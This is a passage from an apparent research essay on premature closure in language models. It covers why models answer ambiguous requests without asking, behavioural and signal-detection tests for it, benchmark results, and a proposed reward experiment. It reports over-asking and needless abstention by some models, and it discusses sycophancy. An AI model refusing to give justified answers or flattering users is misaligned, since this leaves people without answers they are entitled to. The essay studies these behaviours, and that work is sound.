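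If imitation matters, changing the text a model learns from should change its behaviour even when the reward stays the same. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this on habits other than premature closure, including checking one's work and abandoning an approach that has failed. Both were infrequent in the 200,000 mathematical documents they examined. They took two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and continued pretraining one on text rich in these habits and the other on text with few of them. They then trained both with the same reward on Countdown. The first copy roughly matched the 60 per cent or so accuracy of a Qwen model that already had the habits, while the second improved little.

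In a related test, worked examples that showed good habits but reached wrong answers helped as much as correct ones, so the habits mattered more than the correctness of the solutions. This is good evidence that imitation affects what reward can later strengthen, though the test concerned backtracking rather than questions to a user. A similar experiment could add clarifying questions to the training text and then apply a reward that gives no credit for them. If the questions disappeared, reward would be the stronger influence.

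### Failing to notice the ambiguity

A model that can't detect ambiguity won't ask about it, whatever the reward. If this explained why models don't ask, those that recognise more ambiguous questions would ask more often. In Su and Cardie's results, GPT-4.1 recognised five times as many ambiguous questions as GPT-4 but asked about no more of them. However, the prompt requested an answer, which may have discouraged asking.

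Models seem to miss some kinds of ambiguity. When Su and Cardie's models correctly judged a question ambiguous, they cited unclear scope much less often than people did, and they more often cited confusion between people or things with the same name. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) reports that code models asked about incomplete requests more readily than about ambiguous or inconsistent ones. The agents in *AGENTABSTAIN* likewise handled missing details better than ambiguous instructions.

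In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), models had to decide from a conversation alone whether to ask for clarification. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol asked too often, while GPT-4o asked too rarely. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model on the task made its decisions more balanced, so part of the problem is the lack of a skill that even a small model can learn.

Models' internal activity suggests that they often have information about whether a question is ambiguous. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three post-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers told ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91 to 97 per cent accuracy. The researchers then altered the models' activity on ambiguous questions that the models had always answered. Changing three of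 the thousands of values in one layer of a Llama model made it abstain on 52 per cent of these questions from AmbigQA.

This is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because the clear questions were the ambiguous ones with a detail added, such as a date, a place or "NBA", and a classifier could do well by detecting that detail. In one model, a classifier using a single value passed 90 per cent accuracy by the second layer, which would be surprisingly early for a judgement about competing meanings. The same classifiers labelled 89 to 98 per cent of ordinary trivia questions as clear, which makes a purely superficial cue less likely but doesn't rule one out.

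The alteration has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues derived its direction partly from questions on which the models had abstained, so it may push a model toward abstaining in general. They also didn't test any base models, so the results can't show whether the signal exists before post-training. Models probably answer prematurely in some cases because they don't notice the ambiguity, especially when it is subtle. But that can't explain why a model answers a question without comment when it would call the same question ambiguous if asked.

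### Why larger models may settle sooner

Gai and colleagues measured premature confidence on chemistry questions in three Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models more often settled on an answer early in their reasoning. The trend held at every cut-off they tried and among correct answers alone. None of the models had been through reinforcement learning, so the reward account doesn't predict the trend.

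A simpler explanation is that larger models have learned more chemistry. A model that can already answer a question before reasoning would be unlikely to change its answer as it reasons. Looking only at correct answers doesn't remove this effect, because those are the questions the model was most likely able to answer before reasoning. A better comparison would match questions by how accurately each model answers them without reasoning.

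Gai and colleagues also say that larger models gain more from their corrective training, but on the science questions the middle-sized model gained least.

Size may have the opposite effect on ambiguous requests. Zucchet and colleagues argue that scale reduces the curse of ambiguity, and Tang and colleagues found that larger models could reach more of the valid answers to a question. A larger model might therefore settle faster on a clear chemistry question but be more likely to account for both *Jungle Book* films. Results from three models in one family, tested on one subject, can't show whether this is true.

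Base models are also an imperfect example of training without reward. Zucchet and colleagues point out that a growing share of pretraining text comes from other models. Some of those models will have been through preference training or reinforcement learning, so a new base model may learn their habits by imitating their text.

### A motive or a learned policy

Kruglanski argues that people seek closure out of desire, because they find open questions unpleasant and answers a relief. Reward training doesn't require any such desire. It produces a policy, a pattern of responses to situations, and a policy of answering immediately can look just like impatience. For example, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle models seemed to freeze on a failing key only because they had seen too few successful switches.

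The best argument for using the psychological term "need for closure" is that it implies more than "answers too often" does. It implies that seizing on an early answer and freezing on it go together, whichever answer comes first, and that both increase when thinking is tiresome. Psychologists have mostly inferred this need from behaviour, such as how many pages of a file someone asks to see. If a model showed the same pattern, it would be inconsistent to reject the term for models just because nobody had shown that they have feelings.

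People provide some evidence of discomfort with uncertainty beyond their behaviour. They report it on questionnaires, and their bodies can show signs of arousal while a question is unresolved. A model's report of discomfort is much weaker evidence, because the model learned to produce such sentences from text that people wrote.

The stronger objection is that models have not shown the connected pattern. Among Xiao and Yu's agents, those most swayed by the first search result were not the slowest to leave a dead end. Limiting a model's reasoning often leaves abstention unchanged or increases it. In Moon's experiment, one extra line in the prompt made small models abstain on most questions. Such a large change after a minor instruction looks more like a learned response to a cue than a need, although human needs also vary with the situation.

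Calling the behaviour a need could also mislead developers by suggesting a single cause. A model trained on few clarifying questions needs different training from one penalised for asking them, and neither change would help a model that can't detect the second reading. Shaikh and colleagues warn that anthropomorphic descriptions of technology have long been associated with dehumanising people, though their paper uses some for brevity.

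"Premature closure" avoids most of these problems because it names a mistake without implying a cause. "Need for closure" would be justified only if a model pursued certainty by different means as circumstances changed, as people did in Sankaran and colleagues' experiments once they could no longer stop early. An equivalent test would prevent an agent from answering until it had gathered more information. An agent that wanted certainty should search harder, while one that simply had a habit of answering should search minimally and then make the same guess. A policy trained on sufficiently varied tasks might also search harder, so this result wouldn't show that the model felt anything.

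## How to measure closure-seeking as a trait

A useful measure of closure-seeking in a language model has to rely mainly on the model's behaviour. Researchers can also give the model the questionnaire that psychologists usually use to measure the need for closure. This takes much less work than testing the model on hundreds of tasks, but a model's answers about itself are a poor guide to whether it commits too early.

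### Giving the questionnaire to a model

The short version of the Need for Closure Scale, by Roets and Van Hiel, has 15 items. They include:

- "I dislike questions which could be answered in many different ways."
- "When I have made a decision, I feel relieved."
- "I do not usually consult many different opinions before forming my own view."

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, gave this version to 2,058 Americans, who rated their agreement with each item from 1 to 5.

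Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, including a longer version of the closure scale. A single component explained 47 per cent of the differences between models across all the questionnaires. Closure scores correlated with it at 0.91, so it accounts for about 83 per cent of the differences in those scores. Scores for empathy, mindfulness and difficulty controlling emotions correlated with it at least as strongly, although these are very different traits in people.

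The component seems to reflect partly how readily a model attributes experiences to itself and partly its tendency to give socially desirable answers. Human ratings of the items, including ratings of these two properties, explained only 22 per cent of the variation in how strongly items were linked to the component. The researchers also weighted the items by how the models' answers varied together, so an ordinary total score might give somewhat different results. Even so, a difference between two models' closure scores is probably weak evidence about closure.

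A model's answers can be consistent without being valid. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven other questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and English. The answers were consistent enough to identify which model had given them, but they shifted with the language and the prompt. The models gave no usable answer to 13 per cent of the items, ranging from 2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Missing answers would be a particular problem on a closure scale, because a model that declines to say whether it dislikes uncertainty is abstaining, and excluding those non-answers would remove some of the behaviour under study.

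*Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports an early case in which a questionnaire missed the behaviour it was meant to detect. The researchers used a scale of how much a person enjoys thinking, and also tried the Over-Claiming Questionnaire, which measures whether people claim to know the invented items on a list. They hoped it would reveal hallucination, but dropped it after two perfect scores. A model can evidently reject an invented item and still invent facts when it answers an open question.

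Some near-zero correlations involving the closure scale in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) could also be mistaken for evidence that models have no need for closure. A digital twin is a model that is given information about a real person and answers as that person would. Zhang and Ma had twins of Toubia and colleagues' participants fill in a personality questionnaire, then correlated the simulated traits with other scales, including the closure scale.

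Among the people themselves, the need for closure correlated with neuroticism at 0.31 and with openness at −0.23. When the twins had only demographic information, the correlation with neuroticism was between −0.01 and 0.02 in all four models, and the correlation with openness was about −0.15. These figures measure how well a model can reconstruct a stranger's personality from facts such as age and education, not the model's own need for closure.

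### A set of behavioural tests

Seizing and freezing need separate scores because they were unrelated in both Roets's students and Xiao and Yu's search agents. A combined score would be the same for a model that guesses early but readily revises its answer and one that searches carefully but then does not revise its answer.

The main test of seizing would use matched pairs. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table at Luigi's for Friday at seven. In one version the restaurant directory lists two branches of Luigi's, and in the other it lists one. The request is the same in both, so the agent can't use its wording as a cue. The agent passes the pair only if it books the table when there is one branch and holds off on booking when there are two. As in *AGENTABSTAIN*, an agent gets no credit for asking about every request.

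Besides asking, the agent could respond well to the ambiguous version by listing both branches with their free tables, or by stating which branch it assumes and waiting for confirmation before booking. The test should accept all of these responses but record them separately.

The researcher should first check that the model can complete the clear version of the task and can find the ambiguity when told to look for one. If a model passes both checks but still books the wrong branch without mentioning the ambiguity, lack of ability does not explain the error.

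A second test of seizing would measure how much information a model gathers. The model could open up to ten documents, each with a stated penalty, and a solver would compute when further reading stops being worthwhile. The score is the number of worthwhile documents left unopened. The researcher should also swap which answer the first document supports, because a need for closure should make the model stop early whichever answer that is. Requiring the model to answer at points during its reasoning could also measure when it settles on an answer.

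The test should use invented facts, since familiar ones would make it measure memory as well as seizing. Zhang and Ma's twins showed almost no anchoring when they estimated the number of African countries, because the models could usually recall the answer. Three models gave the correct answer, 54, in 93 to nearly 100 per cent of cases.

To measure freezing, the researcher gives the model evidence of known strength after it has answered. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure of its answer, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the new evidence is eight times as likely if the answer is wrong. The odds should fall to 1 to 2, or 33 per cent. If the model reports 60 per cent, its odds have fallen only to 1.5 to 1. The weight it gave the evidence is

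w = ln(odds before / odds after) / ln(strength of evidence),

which here is ln(4/1.5) / ln 8 = 0.47. A weight of 1 is correct, and a weight above 1 is an overreaction. If the model had dropped to 10 per cent, its weight would have been 1.72.

A low weight alone doesn't show freezing, because the model may underweight all evidence. The researcher should therefore present evidence of the same strength to the model before it has committed to an answer, and take the difference:

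freezing = w(before committing) − w(after committing).

The freezing score is 0.43 if the weights are 0.90 and 0.47, and zero if both are 0.47. Half of the evidence should come from a user and half from a document, so that a model's deference to people doesn't hide resistance to facts.

### Noticing ambiguity and being willing to ask

A model may ask fewer questions after training because it has become worse at noticing ambiguity or less willing to ask. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that the strength of a model's evidence for ambiguity follows a bell curve across clear requests, and the same curve shifted upwards across ambiguous ones. The model asks whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

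Let H be the share of ambiguous requests on which the model asks and F the share of clear ones. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.64. Then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F), and
criterion c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2.

Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a higher value means more reluctance to ask. The table uses invented numbers:

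| Model | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 5% | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| After training A | 12% | 1% | 1.15 | 1.75 |
| After training B | 12% | 5% | 0.47 | 1.41 |

Training A and training B both lower the rate at which the model asks questions about ambiguous requests from 30 to 12 per cent. After training A, the model can still tell ambiguous requests from clear ones as well as before and is only less willing to ask, whereas after training B it has lost much of that ability. A researcher who tested only ambiguous requests would see the same decline in both cases.

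The criterion doesn't show by itself whether a model asks too little, since that depends on the costs. Suppose one request in five is ambiguous, and failing to ask about it does five times as much harm as a needless question. The best criterion is then

ln[(0.8 × 1) / (0.2 × 5)] / d′ = −0.20

for a sensitivity of 1.12. A model with that criterion would ask about 78 per cent of the ambiguous requests and 36 per cent of the clear ones. By this standard the invented model was already far too reluctant before training.

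The same calculation changes the interpretation of one of Su and Cardie's results. GPT-4.1 recognised far more of the ambiguous questions than GPT-4 did, but it also called far more of the clear ones ambiguous. The two models' sensitivities are about 0.65 and 0.53, so they differ mostly in how readily they call a question ambiguous. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification no more often than GPT-4, but this is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that noticing ambiguity doesn't lead to asking.

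These estimates need many clear requests. With only 100, a rate of 1 per cent means the model asked one question, and one more would lower the sensitivity (d′) after training A from 1.15 to 0.88. If a model never asks about clear requests, d′ has no finite value without a correction. The two curves may also differ in width. A researcher can check this by varying the stated penalty for asking and seeing whether d′ stays the same.

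### When a missing fact means "no"

Two benchmarks from 2026 already use matched items to test how models treat missing information. In the name of one, *ClosureBench*, "closure" is a term from logic and doesn't refer to wanting an answer. A closed-world assumption treats anything missing from a record as false. For example, if a complete railway timetable lists no train at 3 a.m., there isn't one. An open-world assumption treats missing facts as unknown, while a local closed-world assumption treats only certain kinds of missing fact as false.

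In one scenario from Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, a piece of software has passed its tests, and a rule allows its release if it has passed them and has approval. The record doesn't mention approval. The right answer to whether the software may be released is "unknown" if the record may be incomplete and "false" if it is complete, and the prompt states which assumption applies. The researchers tested 320 scenarios under all three assumptions. In 192 "core" scenarios the answer depends on the assumption, and a model gets credit only if it is right under all three. In a second version, models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. The results, in per cent, were:

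| Model | All answers: right | Core scenarios: right under all three | Asked when it should have denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6 | 78.5 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 | 21.1 |
| Mistral Small | 80.4 | 27.6 | 39.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 | 45.6 |

Ordinary accuracy can hide serious failures. A program that applied one assumption throughout would get 70 per cent of all answers right but fail every core scenario. Five of the six models often asked for information when the record already answered the question, which is the opposite of premature closure. Some also gave up a justified answer too easily. When the list of complete facts became shorter but still covered the question, Llama 4 Scout changed its answer from "false" back to "unknown" in 97 per cent of cases, and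 Mistral Small did so in 79 per cent.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, found that models concluded too much from missing evidence more often than too little. In one of their examples, a user asks whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and the model sees a list of titles without that phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the top 20 search results, or an index of the main track only, the answer is unknown. With a basic prompt, three models wrongly answered "no" in 37 to 76 per cent of the cases where the answer was unknown, but wrongly answered "unknown" in only 1 to 22 per cent of the cases where it was no.

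The two benchmarks tested different models, but their results probably differ partly because they describe completeness differently. Belardinelli and colleagues state outright whether the information is complete, while in Min and colleagues' hardest cases the model has to infer this from the type of source. Under four of Min and colleagues' prompts, models answered 82 to 100 per cent of these cases correctly when the source was complete, but at most 28 per cent when it was partial. When the researchers had models write down what the evidence covered, the most common first mistake was misjudging its coverage. The models may therefore have said "no" because they mistook a partial list for a complete one, rather than because they preferred a definite answer.

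Min and colleagues also observed a shift in criterion. An instruction to prefer "unknown" when in doubt cut one Qwen model's wrong "no" answers from 26.9 to 13.0 per cent, but raised its needless "unknown" answers from 13.2 to 30.6 per cent. If "unknown" counts as the cautious response, sensitivity barely changed, from 1.73 to 1.63, while the criterion fell from 0.25 to −0.31. A different instruction, to reason step by step, raised the model's sensitivity to 2.29. Of the other two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed when told to prefer "unknown", and Gemma became slightly more sensitive.

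### Errors by automated judges

Both benchmarks use fixed labels that a script can check. In open conversation, researchers usually have another model decide whether a reply contains a clarifying question, and even a fairly accurate judge can distort the results. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of clarifying questions but also mistakes 5 per cent of other replies for one. If a model's true rate of asking is p, the judge will report

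0.90p + 0.05(1 − p).

For the invented model, the judge's errors turn true rates of 30 and 5 per cent before training into measured rates of 30.5 and 9.3 per cent, and true rates of 12 and 1 per cent after training A into 15.2 and 5.9 per cent. Sensitivity appears to fall from 0.82 to 0.54, so a researcher would conclude that training had damaged the model's ability to notice ambiguity, though its true sensitivity hardly changed. Most of the distortion comes from the judge's false alarms, because the model rarely asks about clear requests.

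If people label a sample of the replies, the researcher can estimate the judge's error rates and recover the true rate:

p = (reported rate − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05).

The sample has to cover every model and both kinds of request, since a judge may make more mistakes with some styles than others. For example, one model might end its answers with "Would you like more detail?", which a careless judge could count as a clarifying question. A judge can also miss the same second reading as the model it is grading, and mark an answer that covers only one reading as complete. Giving the judge a human-written list of the valid readings would reduce that problem.

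A fixed reply format, such as one with an "ask the user" button, avoids the need for a judge, but the button reminds the model that asking is allowed. Such a reminder can change the model's behaviour a great deal, as in Moon's experiment. The researcher should therefore run some tasks with the button and some in open conversation, and check whether the models rank in roughly the same order in both.

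### What would count as a trait

To count as a trait, closure-seeking would first have to be stable. A model's scores should be similar when a researcher repeats the tests with new items, different wording and another system prompt. Perfect agreement is too much to expect, even from people. When participants in a study by Toubia and colleagues repeated 17 tasks a few weeks later, their answers matched their earlier ones with about 82 per cent accuracy, on a measure that gives partial credit for close answers.

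Scores should also correlate across tasks that have little in common. Unreliable tests weaken such correlations. Two tests with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 can be expected to correlate at no more than √(0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.65, even if they measure the same thing. Small samples also make real correlations harder to detect. With nine models, a correlation has to be above about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, while with 50 models 0.28 is enough. Even 50 models may amount to far fewer independent cases, because many share a developer, training data or a parent model.

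Models ranking in the same order across tasks isn't enough to establish a trait either, as *ClosureBench* shows. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small asked needless questions and gave up justified answers most often, while Llama 4 Maverick did neither. A trait of avoiding closure could explain this pattern, but a general difficulty with applying the rules explains it equally well, since Scout and Mistral Small were also the least accurate models overall and the tasks share the same scenarios.

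A closure score therefore has to predict something that simpler explanations don't:

- **Overconfidence.** Among cases where two models are equally sure of their first guess, the one with the higher closure score should still commit more often. If the difference disappears, confidence was the cause.
- **Sycophancy.** A model with a high score should stop early and resist later evidence even when everything it reads comes from documents and no user has expressed a view.
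- **Low ability.** The score should still matter on problems that both models can solve when they have all the facts, and where both can name the missing fact when told to look for one.

The most demanding check is to predict how models will behave on a new kind of task. A researcher would calculate the scores from medical and coding tasks, for example, publish a forecast of which models will commit too early when booking travel, and only then run the travel tasks. The forecast should beat one based on confidence, sycophancy and accuracy alone. If the seizing scores pass this check but don't correlate with the freezing scores, models tend to commit early but lack the combined tendency that the theory describes in people.

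### A test of whether reward is the cause

Even if measurements firmly establish the trait, it could come from pretraining or imitation rather than reward. To test whether reward causes it, researchers would need to train copies of one base model with rewards that differ only in how much credit they give for asking clarifying questions. Jha and colleagues came close to this test by keeping the questions the same and varying the reward for abstaining, but their exam questions were not ambiguous.

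Every copy would first go through the same supervised fine-tuning, with some examples of clarifying questions, because reward can't strengthen a behaviour that never occurs. The copies would then train on the same mixture of clear and ambiguous requests, with a simulated user who answers any question. A right answer given immediately earns 1. If the model asks first, the reward is

k × (correct − 0.1),

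where "correct" is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 0.1 is the charge for taking up the user's time. Each copy has its own value of k, from 0, which gives no credit for asking, to 1, which gives full credit.

In the earlier invented request with two readings, guessing was right 54 per cent of the time, and asking first raised that to 90 per cent. Asking earns 0.8k on average and guessing earns 0.54, so asking earns more only if k is above about 0.68. If reward drives the behaviour, copies with k at 0.25 or 0.5 should gradually stop asking about such requests, and copies with k at 0.75 or 1 should continue. On clear requests, answering immediately always earns more. The researcher would train several copies at each value of k, because identical runs can turn out differently by chance, and would save checkpoints to see when their behaviour diverges.

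If low-credit copies end up with a higher criterion but the same sensitivity, the reward has made them less willing to ask without making them worse at noticing ambiguity. If all the copies commit equally early, the cause is something other than the reward, perhaps pretraining or the shared fine-tuning.

The tests of document reading and freezing don't involve asking a user anything, so they would then show how far the effect spreads beyond questions. If the low-credit copies also open fewer documents and give less weight to evidence they see after committing, a reward that concerned only questions has produced something like general closure-seeking. The term would not fit copies that have only stopped asking, because the change would be specific to questions.
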